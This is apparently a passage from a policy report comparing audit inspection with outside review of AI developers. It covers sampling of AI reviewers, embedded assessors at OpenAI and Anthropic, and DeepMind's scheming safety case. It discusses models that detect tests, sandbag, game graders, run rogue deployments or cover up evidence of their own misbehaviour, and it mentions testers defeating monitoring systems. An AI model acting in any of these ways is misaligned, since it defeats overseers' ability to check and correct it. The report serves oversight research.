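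That still leaves about 950 files that the AI reviewer passed, and the inspectors have time for only 13 or 14 of them. If 13 random ones are all clean, up to 21% of the passed files could still be bad. The first reading no longer needs sampling, but people still have to sample the AI reviewer's judgments to find out how far to trust it. If it wrongly flagged 20% of sound audits, the inspectors would have 200 flagged files to read and would have to sample those too.

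People can measure an AI reviewer more thoroughly than they can measure an auditor. They can insert 1,000 faults into copies of old files, have the AI reviewer read them overnight, and estimate what share of those faults it catches to within about three percentage points. They can also replay saved runs. Chatrath and colleagues do this to compare rules for deciding which finished cases a person should see, without doing the work again. Replay doesn't work for rules that have a person step in partway through a case, because the AI system might then have done something different.

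Planted errors can also test the rest of the oversight. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a developer instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. However, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so the results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

Findings from a human-checked sample apply more widely when copies of one AI reviewer make all the judgments. An audit firm's 1,000 audits reflect the habits of hundreds of people, whereas one AI reviewer with one set of instructions may judge all 10,000 claims. If people find a flaw in the instructions, they can correct it in every copy at once. But a new version of the model can also introduce a flaw in every copy at once, and measurements of the old version may no longer apply. People should therefore draw a new sample after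 every significant update, even if the last results were good.

Much of the benefit of inspecting human auditors probably comes from the threat of a check, but that threat may have little effect on an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer has no fee or licence to lose, and a fixed model does not become more careful because people will check a sample of its verdicts. Its developers can retrain it on people's judgments of its verdicts, but this requires enough judgments, and the model may learn to satisfy the people checking it instead of finding faults. Checking samples of an AI reviewer's work is therefore valuable mainly for what people learn and change as a result.

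Skilled human judgment remains scarce, and people can miss an AI system's errors or add their own. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A person who approves 200 flagged cases a day is probably in that position. It would be better for that person to read ten cases carefully, some of them chosen at random, and form an opinion on each before seeing the AI reviewer's.

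The PCAOB is beginning to face the same questions about its own inspectors. In June 2026, its inspection division began piloting its first AI assistants, which help staff with tasks such as comment forms and evaluations of firms' quality control. About 90% of the division's data is unstructured, mostly in Word and Excel files, which AI systems can now read. The staff's draft plan for redesigning inspections describes one possible future in which each inspection starts with an AI-assisted first pass, and people then follow up and finalise the results.

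Audit firms are using AI too, so an AI system might soon help to write an audit file and a similar one might help to inspect it. If both overlook the same kind of fault, the inspection could miss it. The PCAOB could reduce this risk by using a different model from the firm's, though different models increasingly make the same mistakes. Its inspectors should also keep reading some randomly chosen files from start to finish without seeing the AI system's notes.

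## Outside review of AI developers' safety processes

Companies that build advanced AI models employ safety teams that test the models, monitor how staff use them and write reports on the risks. These teams are first-tier reviewers, although they work for the company whose products they check. In 2026 several developers invited outside assessors to examine the teams' work, much as audit inspectors examine an auditor's. The developers largely set the terms of these reviews.

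METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work. In 2025 it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This was a form of file review in which METR read internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

### What the assessors may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it lets outsiders read safety-relevant material and report their conclusions because publishing some of that material would help malicious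 actors or competitors.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that same month, was written under older, much tighter terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped publication, though it made no redactions.

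OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. In November the company announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded.
- Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, as they explain in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
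- METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's tests missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this close to contract work.

Transluce's access to OpenAI under an embedded assessment pilot appears much more restrictive than Sam Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI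 refused.

The table compares these arrangements with audit inspection. The middle column describes METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October 2026, most of which took place before the October announcement.

| | PCAOB at an audit firm | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects what is examined | Inspectors, without input from the firm | METR, but Anthropic could decline requests | OpenAI and the assessor agree on a scope |
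| Unpredictable selection | Partly | No random selection reported | Little, since the agreements name the subjects |
| Raw evidence | Audit files and interviews, but not the client's books | Test scores, training metrics and interviews, but not the unreleased models | Selected models, their written reasoning and records of training and tests |
| Control over publication | The PCAOB, but the law keeps some criticisms confidential | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information | The assessor, but OpenAI can request redactions |
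| Consequences of a bad finding | A deadline to fix quality control, and possible enforcement | Publicity | Publicity, and for Transluce, a full report to a board committee |

The assessors at OpenAI have an advantage over audit inspectors because they can test the product itself. METR will be able to run saved versions of a model and try to provoke misbehaviour, whereas an audit inspector can't count the stock in a client's warehouse.

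Advance notice also matters less for a training run that has already finished. OpenAI can't make the run look better afterwards unless somebody alters the records, just as KPMG could do little with a leaked list once it had locked its files. With AI, however, the systems themselves are also a threat to the records. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Choosing the largest run for review is a form of risk-based selection, and even a thorough review of it reveals little about the smaller ones.

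Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This term protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also suppress useful tips, such as an employee's account of a test that nobody wrote up. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

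### Whether the assessors are independent

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

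METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the assessment that ended in October, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It had also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. In Gujarat, by contrast, the factories chose and paid their pollution auditors.

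METR depends on developers for access, which has affected its reports. In early 2026 it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. METR acknowledged that, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had objected to relatively few redactions.

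Each company could also leave that exercise silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and left after a bad result, readers would not know. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to leave, so allowing silent withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. A public list of every company that agreed to take part would solve this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

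The other weakness Gyges identifies, lack of authority, is harder to fix by agreement. An assessor's main sanction is publicity. Publicity may matter a good deal to a company that markets itself on safety, but it is a weak deterrent if readers can't see the evidence.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews have found faults that a careful reader could detect from the developer's files. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because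 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

This resembles a Part I.A finding against an auditor, whose opinion may be right even though the auditor lacked the evidence for it. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version in response, so the review probably improved the report, though it didn't change the verdict.

The August 2026 report led to a more consequential disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that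 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. An audit client whose profit is just below a target faces a similar temptation. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

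METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

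The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many standard tests. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The central estimate was a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are.

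Employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment's code in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

A reader who has only the public benchmark analysis can't rule out either a 10% speed-up or a near tripling. METR estimated a narrower range, partly because it had seen more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers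 had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would want a method that doubles the speed of research. But the redactions leave the second tier almost as hard to check as the first. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, which at least keeps readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one.

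### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet this requirement.

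Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from its published papers. Their results appear in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, but if ordinary controls miss an accidental fault, they might also miss a deliberate one that looks the same, and the saboteur would not have to stay hidden for long.

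The reviewers also judged DeepMind's results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests, and had not specified which tools, memory or safeguards belonged to the system it was assessing. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

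Some of these criticisms may be unfair to DeepMind. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as exploratory research. They also set out to show that the system was not safe. That is a good way to find weak points, but it will probably turn up gaps in almost any argument, so the number of gaps is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. DeepMind also deserves credit for publishing enough of its argument for outsiders to criticise.

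### Testing the model and examining the developer

Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model can't by themselves justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Developers also need evidence about how they build, change and supervise their models. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices don't accept product tests alone, and AI developers have at least as much reason to look beyond them. A test covers one version of a model on chosen tasks. Staff may later give the same model new tools or let it run with less supervision, and no one can tell from the test result whether anyone has to approve the change.

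Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

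Conversely, a developer can follow good procedures and still produce an unsafe model, just as Adelphia's auditor followed its procedure for risky clients and still did a bad audit. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, two of them dangerous, and its policy forbids using any model that fails a safety test. If the test detects half of dangerous models, one dangerous model will pass on average. An assessor who checks the records will find that the developer tested all 20 models and used none that failed.

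In auditing, researchers can check whether firms with better quality control have fewer restatements, but AI developers have no comparable record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and no standardised claims for an outsider to verify. Good scores on the existing tests may mean only that training taught the model to game them. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing.

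This is a strong objection to certifying a developer as safe on the basis of its procedures, but a weaker one to checking whether particular procedures work. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and reported their results in October. Someone who read only the monitoring policies would probably have missed these weaknesses. The exercises did not produce a miss rate, because the testers looked for attacks that would work instead of trying a representative set.

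### European powers of inspection

In the European Union, a regulator can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents from developers. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

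The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the European market, or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a much larger penalty than embarrassment over an assessor's report.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might be unable to oversee some models that companies use only internally. Voluntary review only partly fills this gap. Transluce will examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but under its agreement it cannot publish the results for such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

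The Commission will also need people who can do the work. METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the same few organisations advise the regulator and assess developers by invitation, the regulator may miss the same problems they do.

### How to measure what these reviews miss

No study seems to have measured what outside reviews of AI developers miss. METR found a miscounted survey answer, but nobody knows how many similar errors it overlooked. Overseers could check these reviews with three of the designs used to check human reviewers.

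Blind re-performance would be a good way to check the disputed estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. A second team could receive the same unredacted evidence as METR, without METR's conclusions, and make its own estimate. If one team arrived at 1.3 and the other at 3, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on judgment. If they agreed, readers could put more trust in a conclusion whose evidence they can't see. METR's assessment took a little over half a person-year, so repeating it would be affordable. The main obstacle is that Anthropic would have to show its secrets to more people.

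Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many problems both teams missed. Suppose one team finds ten problems in a safety case and another finds eight, four of which are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it notices about 40% of problems. If its eight are 40% of the total, there are about 20 problems. The teams found 14 different ones between them, so both missed about six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low if both teams notice the same obvious problems and overlook the same subtle ones.

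Barrett and colleagues may already have suitable data, because each team member read the safety case and listed concerns independently before the group discussed them. With little extra work, future reviewers could publish how much their lists overlap. They would first have to agree on which concerns were valid, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

Planting errors would measure more directly how often assessors catch problems. Transluce will have access to a large number of transcripts from OpenAI's earlier training and tests. Suppose OpenAI and an outside referee secretly add 40 transcripts of known misbehaviour, and the assessors notice 26 of them. Their sensitivity is about 65%, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points. If they also find 13 genuine cases, the true number is probably around 20. A developer could also plant a few wrong figures in a copy of its risk report,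 provided the assessors had agreed to such tests in advance and the referee removed the errors before anyone relied on the report.

Random selection requires a complete list. An assessor could ask the developer for a list of all its training runs and tests, check it against records of computer use, and select a random sample as well as the largest or most worrying entries. The developer would then have less reason to take care only with the runs it expected outsiders to examine.

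A random sample would still be a poor way to find rare misbehaviour. Even if 300 transcripts drawn from a million were all clean, as many as 10,000 of the million could be bad.
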